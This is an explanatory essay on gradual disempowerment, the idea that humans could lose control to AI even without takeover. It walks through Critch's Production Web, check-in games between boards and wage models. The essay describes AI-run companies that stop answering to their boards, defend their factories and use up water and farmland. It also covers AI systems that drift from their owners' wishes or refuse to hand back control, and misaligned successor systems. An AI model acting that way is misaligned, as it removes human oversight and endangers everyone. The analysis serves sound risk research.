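# Gradual disempowerment in a world of rival AI systems that each serve their human principals

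## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is a possible future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step and cannot win it back, even though no AI system ever seizes power. The best-known statement of the idea is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues released the paper in January 2025 and presented a version that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Most earlier writing on the dangers of AI concerned abrupt takeovers, in which a system acquires goals of its own, deceives the people who built it and takes control.

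Kulveit and colleagues think humans could collectively lose control even if every AI system does what the person or organisation behind it wants. They think this could happen even when many rival companies and states have such systems, so that none can dictate to the rest. This seems strange at first, because obedience ought to keep the machines under human control and rivalry ought to stop any one group of humans from ruling the others. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up their view when introducing a 2025 interview with one of them, David Duvenaud: humans lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

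Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. If AI can do all the work and all the fighting more cheaply, states will no longer need their citizens, even if the AI is obedient, just as a company whose AI systems obey its owners perfectly will have no use for staff.

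How convincing the claim is depends a good deal on what its terms mean. Tom Davidson, who researches how small groups could use AI to seize power, wrote a critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit's first comment in reply was that the debate needed a better account of what "misalignment" is.

### Powers and principals

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, meant the term to cover much more than a world government. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone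 follows and enforces. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton can contain people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

A world with a singleton is unipolar. A multipolar world has several independent powers (states, companies or AI-run organisations), none of which can dictate to the rest. Scholars of international relations often reserve "multipolar" for worlds with three or more centres of power and call a world with two "bipolar" (EA Forum entry on polarity, 2021). The looser usage, in which two are enough, suits gradual disempowerment better because what matters is whether anyone can impose a rule on everyone.

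Multipolar worlds can differ a lot. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) separates an "AI-oligopoly", with a few AIs in a fairly stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many, and treats the two as ends of a sliding scale. The difference matters for any remedy that relies on agreement, because three governments can negotiate a limit on what they do, but three million companies need somebody to enforce it. Polarity refers to the number of powers rather than the number of machines, so one world government that runs a million AI systems is a singleton.

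The principal of an AI system is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. One-to-one alignment means the system does what its principal wants, whatever the effect on everyone else. This definition is simple enough to apply when the principal is one person, but a finance ministry's system might serve the minister or the ministry, and the two can want different things. Kulveit assumes that the AI systems of institutions will serve the institution's interests ahead of those of the people nominally in charge. Davidson asks why the people in charge would not notice this and change the system's goals.

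### What "aligned" can mean

In its weakest sense, alignment means obedience to instructions. A loyal system also gives its principal truthful advice, even when it is unwelcome, and pursues the principal's real interests where these differ from the literal instruction. The most demanding standard is service to humanity, which requires a system to act on roughly what people in general would agree on if they knew more and had reflected longer. Researchers often call this humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition".

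If the owner of a media company wants more viewers, an obedient system makes the programmes more addictive. A loyal system first warns her that viewers may turn against the company and that her own children watch the programmes too. If she still wants more viewers, it makes the programmes more addictive. Only a system that serves humanity gives weight to the viewers' interests for their own sake. One-to-one alignment therefore covers both obedience and loyalty, and even complete loyalty leaves outsiders unprotected unless the principal cares about them or has to take them into account.

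In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit says he assumes the level at which an AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. This is more than obedience, since the developer must approve of the result, but it does not clearly include giving unwelcome warnings, as a loyal adviser would. It also refers to the developer, who may be neither the customer using the system nor the citizen living with the consequences. Kulveit concedes that his scenario does depend on misaligned AI if "aligned" means service to humanity.

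Davidson accepts that this clears up part of the disagreement, but he is still not convinced. If the danger arises only with AI that behaves this well, he considers it a much smaller worry than AI that seeks power. He thinks the scenario is most distinctive in the middle case, where systems do not seek power but persistently fail to represent people's interests. He doubts this case would last, because people could use millions of fast AI researchers to improve alignment.

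### Who loses, and how much

"Humanity loses influence" can describe three different outcomes. Most people might lose it while a large minority, such as substantial property owners, keep theirs. Everyone outside a small elite might lose it, leaving the heads of a few states and AI companies in charge, perhaps dozens or hundreds of people. Or everyone might lose it, including presidents and chief executives. Where a few people keep or gain influence, the result is power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that everyone could lose influence, whereas Davidson thinks that without misaligned AI, a small elite would probably keep theirs. An argument that wage earners will lose their bargaining power is good evidence that most people will lose influence, but very little evidence about whether the president of the United States will.

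The degree of loss also varies. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished between a type of agent being outcompeted in the relative sense, where its share of all resources keeps shrinking though it may not get any poorer, and in the absolute sense, where its possessions dwindle until it dies out. Applied to people, relative disempowerment means they stay well off but control a shrinking share of decisions and resources, while absolute disempowerment means they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

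Some invented numbers illustrate how relative loss can turn into absolute loss. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive all of them. Decades later it produces 10,000 units, and people receive 400. They are four times as rich, but their share has fallen from 100 per cent to 4 per cent. Now suppose AI-run companies want the same land and energy as people do, and bid up the price of both tenfold. The 400 units then buy only as much land and energy as 40 units used to, so people can afford less of both than when they received 100. Duvenaud expects roughly this sequence, with perhaps a long and comfortable period before trouble starts, once the machine economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce. He is not certain of this outcome, and told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

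People disagree about whether relative loss alone would be a catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom thought it depended on how much potential was wasted. But in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) called it a disaster even if the agents we value survive in undiminished numbers, because their competitors would use up resources that could have served better purposes. He allowed that such competitors could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total available to everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing what problem to work on, mentions futures in which benevolent AI systems run society and humans flourish, which some readers may find acceptable. The worry is about humans losing control by accident, in a way that few people would endorse.

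### Where the idea came from

The core of the argument goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper, whose appendix outlines, in eleven links, how civilisation might end in an "evolutionary whimper". Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they can evolve far faster than people. Agents who spend some of their resources on "hobbies", activities that are worthwhile but not maximally productive, fall behind agents who do not. A society could tax the non-hobbyists to offset their advantage, but rival societies without the tax would eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton might be able to prevent this. In the 2004 paper he imagined minds that outsource more and more of their own functions, from arithmetic to decisions about their personal lives, until perhaps nobody conscious is left to benefit.

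Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave more everyday examples of the problem in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). In each, one competitor sacrifices something it values for an advantage, its rivals do the same, and all of them end up without the thing they valued and no further ahead. "Ascended Economy?" (2016) applies this idea to business and describes an economy in which automated companies trade with one another and people no longer take part.

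In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a society that becomes very good at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as reported profits, and slowly loses control of what it cannot measure. Christiano's systems are probably less aligned than Kulveit assumes AI systems to be, and a commenter on Davidson's essay raised this question. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focused on the process connecting AI systems rather than on individual systems. His 2021 post, which LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* lists first among its readings, introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process, such as competitive pressure, that continues no matter which actors carry out its steps. His main illustration was the Production Web, a story of automated companies that slip out of human control.

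The competitive trap was already familiar by the time of the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues added an explanation of why large institutions serve people at all and how failure in one area of life spreads to others. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated their subject as the second phase of a longer contest. In his account, people who win the first phase must still find an equilibrium in which they keep effective control while AI outdoes them in essentially every domain. The idea has since reached a general audience. In October 2026, Shaun Raviv reported on it for CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, where one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

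### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people influence large institutions. Explicit control works through mechanisms that exist for the purpose, such as voting and consumer choice. Implicit alignment arises because institutions depend on people's work, taxes, service or attention, and so tend to serve them. For example, a government that needs tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy whether or not they can vote. AI threatens implicit alignment most directly, since it can remove institutions' need for people without anyone repealing a law or cancelling an election.

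80,000 Hours divides the whole argument into six claims. Some of them require rivalry, while others require only that human work becomes dispensable.

| Step | Claim | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, governments and other large systems roughly serve human interests. | Neither; it describes the present |
| 2 | Voting, consumer demand and reliance on human work and thought keep them that way. | Neither |
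| 3 | Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well. | Only that human work becomes dispensable |
| 4 | AI may outcompete people for key roles, partly by pursuing its directions more ruthlessly, and this can worsen the drift. | Competition, though not necessarily between top-level powers |
| 5 | When one system drifts away from human interests, others become more likely to follow. | Only that the systems influence one another |
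| 6 | People could lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out. | Something that stops people from reversing course; rivalry between powers is one candidate |

The argument starts from the modest claim that societies are roughly aligned with human interests. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that societies wage wars and cause harmful pollution, and bases the claim on long-run growth in population, wealth and life expectancy. The argument depends more on its third claim, which assumes that votes and purchases will not be enough to keep institutions aligned with people once those institutions stop needing them. Someone who trusts elections and property rights to hold by themselves can reject the argument at this step.

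Davidson has a good objection to the fifth claim. If the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, and all three start out serving people reasonably well, why would they not keep each other on course? One of the paper's authors replied that close links can work in either direction. That seems right, but it means that the links only spread a drift away from serving people. The drift itself must start with either the loss of dependence on people or competition.

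Competition between firms under a single government is enough to push people out of key roles. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders. The firm prospers, so its competitors adopt AI too, and nobody involved feels any loss of power at this stage. The same could happen in a world with one supreme authority, if that authority allowed it.

Rivalry between the top-level powers matters when people want to reverse their disempowerment. A state that taxes its AI companies heavily to keep people in work may fall behind states that do not, which is Bostrom's point about hobbyists again. No higher authority can make every state adopt the tax. Other obstacles would exist even without foreign rivals. A board that overrules its AI may see the share price fall sharply because the AI had the better strategy, and officials may no longer understand the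 systems behind public services well enough to change them.

Duvenaud argues that rivalry between nations helped to create democracy, because nations that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. He expects the same rivalry to favour governments that restrict civil liberties once machines do the work and the fighting.

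## Automated companies that outrun their boards

Companies make a good first test of the argument because they already compete hard and have fairly clear principals, namely their shareholders and the boards they elect. If these people could lose control of companies whose AI systems did as they were told, voters would have reason to worry too, since they have weaker control over institutions.

The best-known story of this kind is the Production Web, from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). In the story, humanity goes extinct without any single person or machine causing it.

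### The Production Web

The story begins with competing technology companies selling management assistants, programs that study a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and settle some disputes between colleagues. It spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind. It replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

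The most automated companies close deals fastest, and over time they trade mostly with one another. Critch imagines a network of companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given electricity, raw materials and a site. Eventually the network needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the network develops an assistant that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

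At this point the public is doing well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for an audit. Even worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

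By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone. Disempowerment goes from relative to absolute as the companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

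### Different routes to the same ending

Critch gives three slow versions of the story and, later in the post, a faster one. The version above is 1a, the first slow one. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Companies use it to build negotiating software, and an assistant that takes over management comes later.

Version 1c goes back to management software but gives banks and governments a more active part. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies' transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone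 who depends on them.

Competitive pressure to produce drives all three slow versions, which all end in extinction. This pressure is Critch's main example of a robust agent-agnostic process, a term he explains with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since different people lead at different moments and it hardly matters who. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

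A robust process probably has some control loop that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, slower ways of producing things, including human labor, lose business to faster ones. From this, one can predict that people will lose their jobs and authority without knowing whether managers or engineers will go first. Critch warns against treating the process itself as an agent with its own aims.

The idea also changes which remedies look promising. People who focus on individual AI systems will try to give each one a strong preference against pushing people aside, while those who focus on the process will try to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and help companies cooperate. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and perhaps necessary, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure is tolerable. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him develop the concept, thought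 the most likely route to disaster would be particular market failures, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

Critch's three stories illustrate what a robust process is, but they cannot show that any real process is robust, because he chose the same ending for each. Better evidence would come from real industries in which different actors moved first and people lost control anyway. The stories also assume that companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. One reader, who ranked the post among the most important on the subject, objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated ones. These obstacles would slow the process, but they would stop it only if they were permanent.

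### Are the companies simply misaligned?

Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic problem in the discussion of Critch's post. Kosoy wrote that the story's AI systems fail in the usual way, by not pursuing the goals of their own users and owners. She accepted that several well-aligned systems might still do badly together. But she argued that people with aligned systems could ask them how to cooperate, and that the systems would have a reason to become more cooperative if there was even a small chance that their rivals would do the same.

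Christiano pointed out that an aligned company would do most of what Critch describes. It would automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible. He asked where such a company uses its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition may force a company to produce a lot and reinvest most of what it earns, but it does not determine what anyone does with the eventual proceeds. For example, a wheat farmer in a competitive market has to farm efficiently, but she can still spend her income on her children.

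Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not sit down with the board and explain the danger. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running out, machines that manage to secure electricity for factories would not put the same effort into securing what their owners need to stay alive. Critch's text describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters left over from the early days of the software boom, which Christiano read as an admission that the companies are misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned".

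As first written, the Production Web is poor evidence that people could lose control to AI systems that do what their principals want. Critch gives a better version of the story in his replies. An automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The board then notices that these meetings are making the company too slow to compete, and tells the AI to act without checking in. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, presumably because regulators are suspicious when competitors agree to slow down.

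Christiano was not satisfied, because he considers a system misaligned if it keeps him happy with each decision while drifting further and further from what he really wants. The same goes for a system that takes his property and does not return it when he asks, even if daily supervision would have prevented this.

Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed mainly about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a system that needs them is only slightly misaligned, and competition deserves most of the blame when a board gives them up. If each check-in takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, its makers never really aligned it. This seems right to me. The test is too simple for every case, but researchers could measure how much effort a check-in takes.

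Critch also described a second mechanism, in which two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture that cares only about efficiency grows inside one of them. The subculture makes its host more productive, and by the time the rival culture feels threatened, the host's leaders are too weak to restrain it. The rival then lets a similar subculture grow. The two subcultures cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves do, and eventually overwhelm both.

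Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation, arguing that American widget makers who gave their know-how to Chinese widget makers would lose money and be driven out of business by competitors. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Christiano's argument is stronger, because a deal that benefits both companies ordinarily benefits their shareholders too. He also estimated that preserving human values puts a competitor at very little disadvantage, and Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that governments with honest AI advisers would intervene. Both points matter most for rivalry between states.

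### Two boards and their check-ins

The check-in story is easier to assess as a game. The payoffs below are illustrative, with higher numbers better and Board A's payoff first.

| | Board B keeps check-ins | Board B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Board A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Board A drops them** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. Dropping them is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both boards end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen without either AI disobeying or deceiving anyone.

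Real boards face the same rivals repeatedly, so they can both keep their check-ins. Suppose each board keeps its check-ins until the other drops its own, then drops them for good. Let *d* be the value a board places on a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now. Keeping check-ins forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while dropping them first is worth 4 now and 2 in every later quarter, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping them is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Most boards are surely that patient, unless they fear that the company will not survive the next quarter.

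The arrangement also depends on how soon each board can detect cheating. If a board needs *k* quarters to notice that its rival has stopped supervising its AI, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ ½. With *d* at 0.9, the arrangement survives a delay of six quarters but not seven. Delays this long are quite possible, because outsiders may find it hard to tell a real check-in from a meeting where the directors approve everything.

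A government could change the payoffs by fining companies that drop check-ins. Any fine above 1 makes keeping them the better choice, whatever the other board does. Companies already pay for audits because the law requires them, and they could pay for check-ins too. But a country without the fine would attract companies from countries that have it, an objection found in version 1c of the Production Web, and governments would then face much the same choice as the boards.

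The payoffs also show a gap in Critch's argument. When both boards drop their check-ins, each gets 2, which is disappointing but not catastrophic. Suppose instead that shareholders would lose everything, so that each board gets 0. A board whose rival has dropped its check-ins now does better by keeping its own, since 1 is more than 0, and an honest AI would tell it so. Dropping them is therefore no longer always the best choice. Two well-advised boards could still lose everything if each gambled that the other would keep its check-ins, but not through a series of steps that were each in their interest.

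Companies are trapped again if there are many of them and each does only a little of the damage. In another example with invented numbers, each of a hundred companies gains 1 by dropping check-ins, but doing so makes every company, including itself, lose 0.05. Each company therefore gains a net 0.95 by dropping them, whatever the others do, but if all hundred drop them, each gains 1 and loses 5. Pollution works this way, and so might the depletion of water or farmland in Critch's story. His mechanism is therefore more convincing for a crowded market than for a few giant companies, whose directors can see that they would be causing much of the harm themselves.

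One participant in the discussion wondered why the automated chief executives would not propose a deal themselves, since many of them would see the problem coming. They could probably help a great deal with drafting terms and checking compliance. But Critch and Christiano agreed that an aligned system does not automatically succeed at bargaining, and it is harder to get a hundred companies to agree than two.

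### Does obedience count as alignment?

Whether Critch's chief executive is aligned depends on the standard. If alignment means obedience, it clearly is, because it stopped asking for approval when the board told it to.

If the directors ordered it to skip meetings, a loyal AI chief executive would warn them first, as Critch's may do. If they insisted, it would still act on what they care about. It would contact them about anything very important, keep the company's assets within their reach, and hand back control when asked. This need not slow the company much from day to day. The directors might well stop understanding their own business and come to rely on the AI to judge whether they should overrule it. But the company would not stop paying out to its owners or refuse to shut down. If it did, Christiano would be right to call the AI misaligned.

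An AI that served humanity would refuse to use up the drinking water even if every shareholder approved. By this standard, Critch's chief executive is misaligned from the start. But boards have little reason to buy an AI that serves humanity if their competitors are using obedient ones.

So loyal AI could produce the first half of the Production Web, in which people hand over decisions and lose track of what companies are doing. The second half, in which owners cannot regain control of their companies, also requires something to go wrong with the AI. Critch came close to accepting this when he agreed with Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter. Shah wrote that poor coordination and poor alignment both made the story plausible, and that it would no longer seem very plausible if either problem became much less serious.

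### Small errors and risky successors

Critch still doubts that companies will wait for AI as loyal as Christiano has in mind. He expects them to deploy systems once they are reliable enough to benefit the company, a lower standard than being safe for everyone. He also objects to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because small imperfections can compound, just as 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is very far from one.

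If an AI makes a million decisions and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are acceptable is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and it counts a single error as failure even if someone corrects it. The same figures imply about 100 bad decisions in a million, a record that many companies run by people would welcome.

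If someone catches and reverses 99 per cent of the errors before they do lasting harm, the chance of making all million decisions without an uncorrected error rises to about 37 per cent. If they catch 99.9 per cent, it rises to about 90 per cent. This supports Critch's argument in one respect, because check-ins catch errors and the boards in his scenario have just abolished them, though other safeguards might remain, such as auditors, customers or a second AI that reviews the first.

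The decisions are probably not independent either, because companies that use copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw with a 0.01 per cent chance of existing would spoil either all million decisions or none, so there would be a 99.99 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong. Shared flaws thus make trouble less likely than Critch calculated, but much worse when it happens, because they affect every company at once.

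Another commenter on Critch's post described how small imperfections might combine. Two AI systems that each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources are mostly aligned, yet they might compete so ruthlessly for resources that they make the Earth uninhabitable. But the same commenter argued that systems that chose long-term plans by asking what people would approve of would not behave this way, and that systems that bargained so badly would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

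A defender of the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues gave a simpler example of how an honest and obedient AI might lead a company into danger. The AI tells its principals that it can build a successor that has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned but, if aligned, will let them win or at least survive. It asks whether they want it, and they say yes.

Accepting the successor can even be sensible for the company. Suppose the company has a 30 per cent chance of surviving without it. Directors who care only about the company will prefer a successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. But other people bear much of the risk from a misaligned successor, and rival boards have the same incentive. If ten boards accept and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten successors are aligned is only about 35 per cent.

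A critic of the paper answered that this would be a failure to align AI, hastened by competition, and that calling it gradual disempowerment hides the real problem. The critic then tried to estimate how much caution would reduce the chance of a good result. In the critic's example, there are two AI companies, and only one cares about keeping people in control. That company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead. If it spends a month on safety, it still has a one in three chance of finishing first. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the chance of a good result is one in six, compared with one in two if alignment had needed no extra work.

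That is a heavy sacrifice, but the critic expects companies to make it only once, after which aligned AI can help keep later systems aligned. The paper's defender expects them to make it repeatedly, because verifying that a system is aligned will remain expensive even when it is, and companies willing to release it on a hunch will get ahead of those that check. The example of the risky successor is much more worrying if the defender is right, because companies would then be gambling again with each new generation of AI.

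### What companies delegate today

Companies have so far followed the order in version 1b, starting with engineering. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of discussions among software developers, reports that their field leads in delegating work to AI agents and that similar practices are now emerging in writing, research, data analysis and design. Developers still supervise the work they delegate, but that supervision is now spread across the development process, from setting goals and limits to evaluating the result.

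Software that takes over a manager's continuing responsibilities is less advanced. *Work Agents*, a survey published in October 2026, lists it as a direction for research. In its example, a manager wants a report for a regular meeting. To produce one report, an agent has to find the right records and resolve discrepancies. To take responsibility for all the later ones, it also has to follow revisions, obtain missing information and act before each deadline. The survey also describes future agents that would weigh new evidence as a trusted analyst does, and systems that would coordinate several teams. Together these would come fairly close to Critch's management assistant, although in the survey's example people still approve changes before anyone uses the report.

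The broadest evidence about companies comes from *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Armstrong and Shah interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers. Where companies used generative AI, employees did less of the work themselves and supervised more. Some customer service staff had gone from talking to customers to overseeing a chatbot's conversations with them. Armstrong and Shah compare this to what happened to machinists when computers began to control milling machines. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

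Some of their findings suggest that companies can resist this process. Companies used the technology in very different ways, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have considerable freedom to decide how it affects jobs. Many companies blocked ChatGPT at first because they worried about errors and leaks of confidential data. But the study covers only the early stages of adoption, when companies that chose badly have had little time to lose out to competitors. If Critch's argument is right, companies will become more alike later. The study also concerns employees and their tasks, such as customer service agents who supervise chatbots, so it is only weak evidence about whether boards will keep control of their chief executives.

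Counting AI users can overstate how much people delegate to AI. About half of American workers said in January 2026 that they used AI, according to Armstrong and Shah. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes use from delegation, which it defines as a decision to transfer rights and responsibilities for a task or decision to an AI system. By that definition, a board that lets an AI set prices has delegated a decision, while an employee who asks a chatbot to improve an email has only used AI. The product managers in the study delegated selectively, and the paper's subtitle includes the warning that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors".

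Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), a news report on the MIT study, describes an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may pay less attention over time, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. A board could then hold every scheduled check-in and still miss important errors. A law requiring check-ins would help little unless the directors could still understand what they were approving.

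Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how large a role AI plays in major corporate decisions, which would be more informative than counting users or supervised tasks. To assess Critch's argument, it would be especially useful to know how often directors overrule their AI systems, and whether they do so less in highly competitive industries than in sheltered ones.

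## An economy that people own but no longer work in

Most people have no seat on a board, so they would gain little directly if every board kept control of its company's AI. They influence the economy mainly by working in it and by spending what they earn.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas work mostly for their own benefit, but together they supply a cup of coffee because customers will pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs too. Companies pay wages and learn what people want from how workers spend them. Workers can also go on strike or avoid industries they disapprove of.

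If AI does the work, people stop earning wages, and companies will produce for whoever still has money. Strikes become less effective when software can replace the strikers, and harmful industries no longer have trouble finding staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of the damage to come early, because neither companies nor individuals have much reason to pay for years of training in work that AI will soon do.

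But people already spend more than they earn in wages, as the figures of 70 and 60 per cent suggest. Some of the difference comes from pensions, dividends, rents and benefits. If such income could replace wages entirely, people might continue to steer production without working.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model what might happen to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines become able to do harder tasks over time. Production needs some of every task, so extra machines cannot fully make up for a shortage of people in the tasks that only people can do.

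Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks humans still do. It also pushes people out of the automated tasks, so more of them compete for the remaining ones. Wages tend to rise while little of the work is automated and fall once most of it is. Investment helps workers by adding capital, which includes machines, buildings and anything else that people can produce and then use in production. More capital makes human labour scarcer by comparison, so wages depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation.

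With the settings Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, total output is

*Y* = *A* / (*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²/*L*)

where *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is general productivity. The wage is the amount that one more unit of labour would add to output. The formula applies until *Φ* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). Past that point labour is no longer scarce, and a unit of it earns only what a unit of capital earns.

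The table applies this formula to their starting values, with the initial wage set to 100. The numbers are illustrative.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Doubling the capital keeps wages above their starting level even when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, but makes almost no difference to wages at 90 per cent. At that point output is about 2.4 times its starting level, and wages have fallen by almost two thirds.

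In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The economy then grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. In a faster scenario, with full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, adds that wages may decline if automation proceeds too quickly, even if it is never complete.

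These results depend on a limit to how hard human tasks can get. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh defend the limit by pointing out that the human brain has finite computing power. It is hard to see why machines would never match that power. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, after investment has caught up. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Scarce minerals or land would hold back investment, and wages would then eventually fall even if harder tasks never ran out.

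### What the American figures show

American workers already receive a smaller share of income than at any time on record. Employee compensation, including benefits, was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income (the total income from production, which in theory equals GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7 per cent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

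Labour's share has not necessarily dropped by ten percentage points since Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60 per cent. Their figure comes from an international dataset that counts at least part of what self-employed people make as payment for their work, whereas employee compensation leaves the self-employed out. Suppose total income is 100, employees receive 50, and self-employed people receive 10, of which 8 is payment for their work. Labour's share is then 50 per cent if only employees are counted, or 58 per cent if the work of the self-employed is included. The Bureau's series also includes an estimate for the self-employed, but it leaves out farms and government. It divides labour compensation by the value that nonfarm businesses add (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*).

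It is safer to compare a measure of labour's share with its own past. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). So the decline is real, and the share is less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But today's kind of AI did not exist in 2001, so it cannot have started the decline.

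It may have contributed more recently, but one data series is not enough to tell, because profits can also outgrow pay when companies face less competition or move work abroad. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2 per cent and output by 2.6 per cent, while hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation. This does not look like mass replacement of workers, but it is also roughly what one would expect in the early years of Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, when wages are still growing. Researchers could learn more by comparing industries that have automated heavily with similar ones that have not.

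### If the machines own nothing

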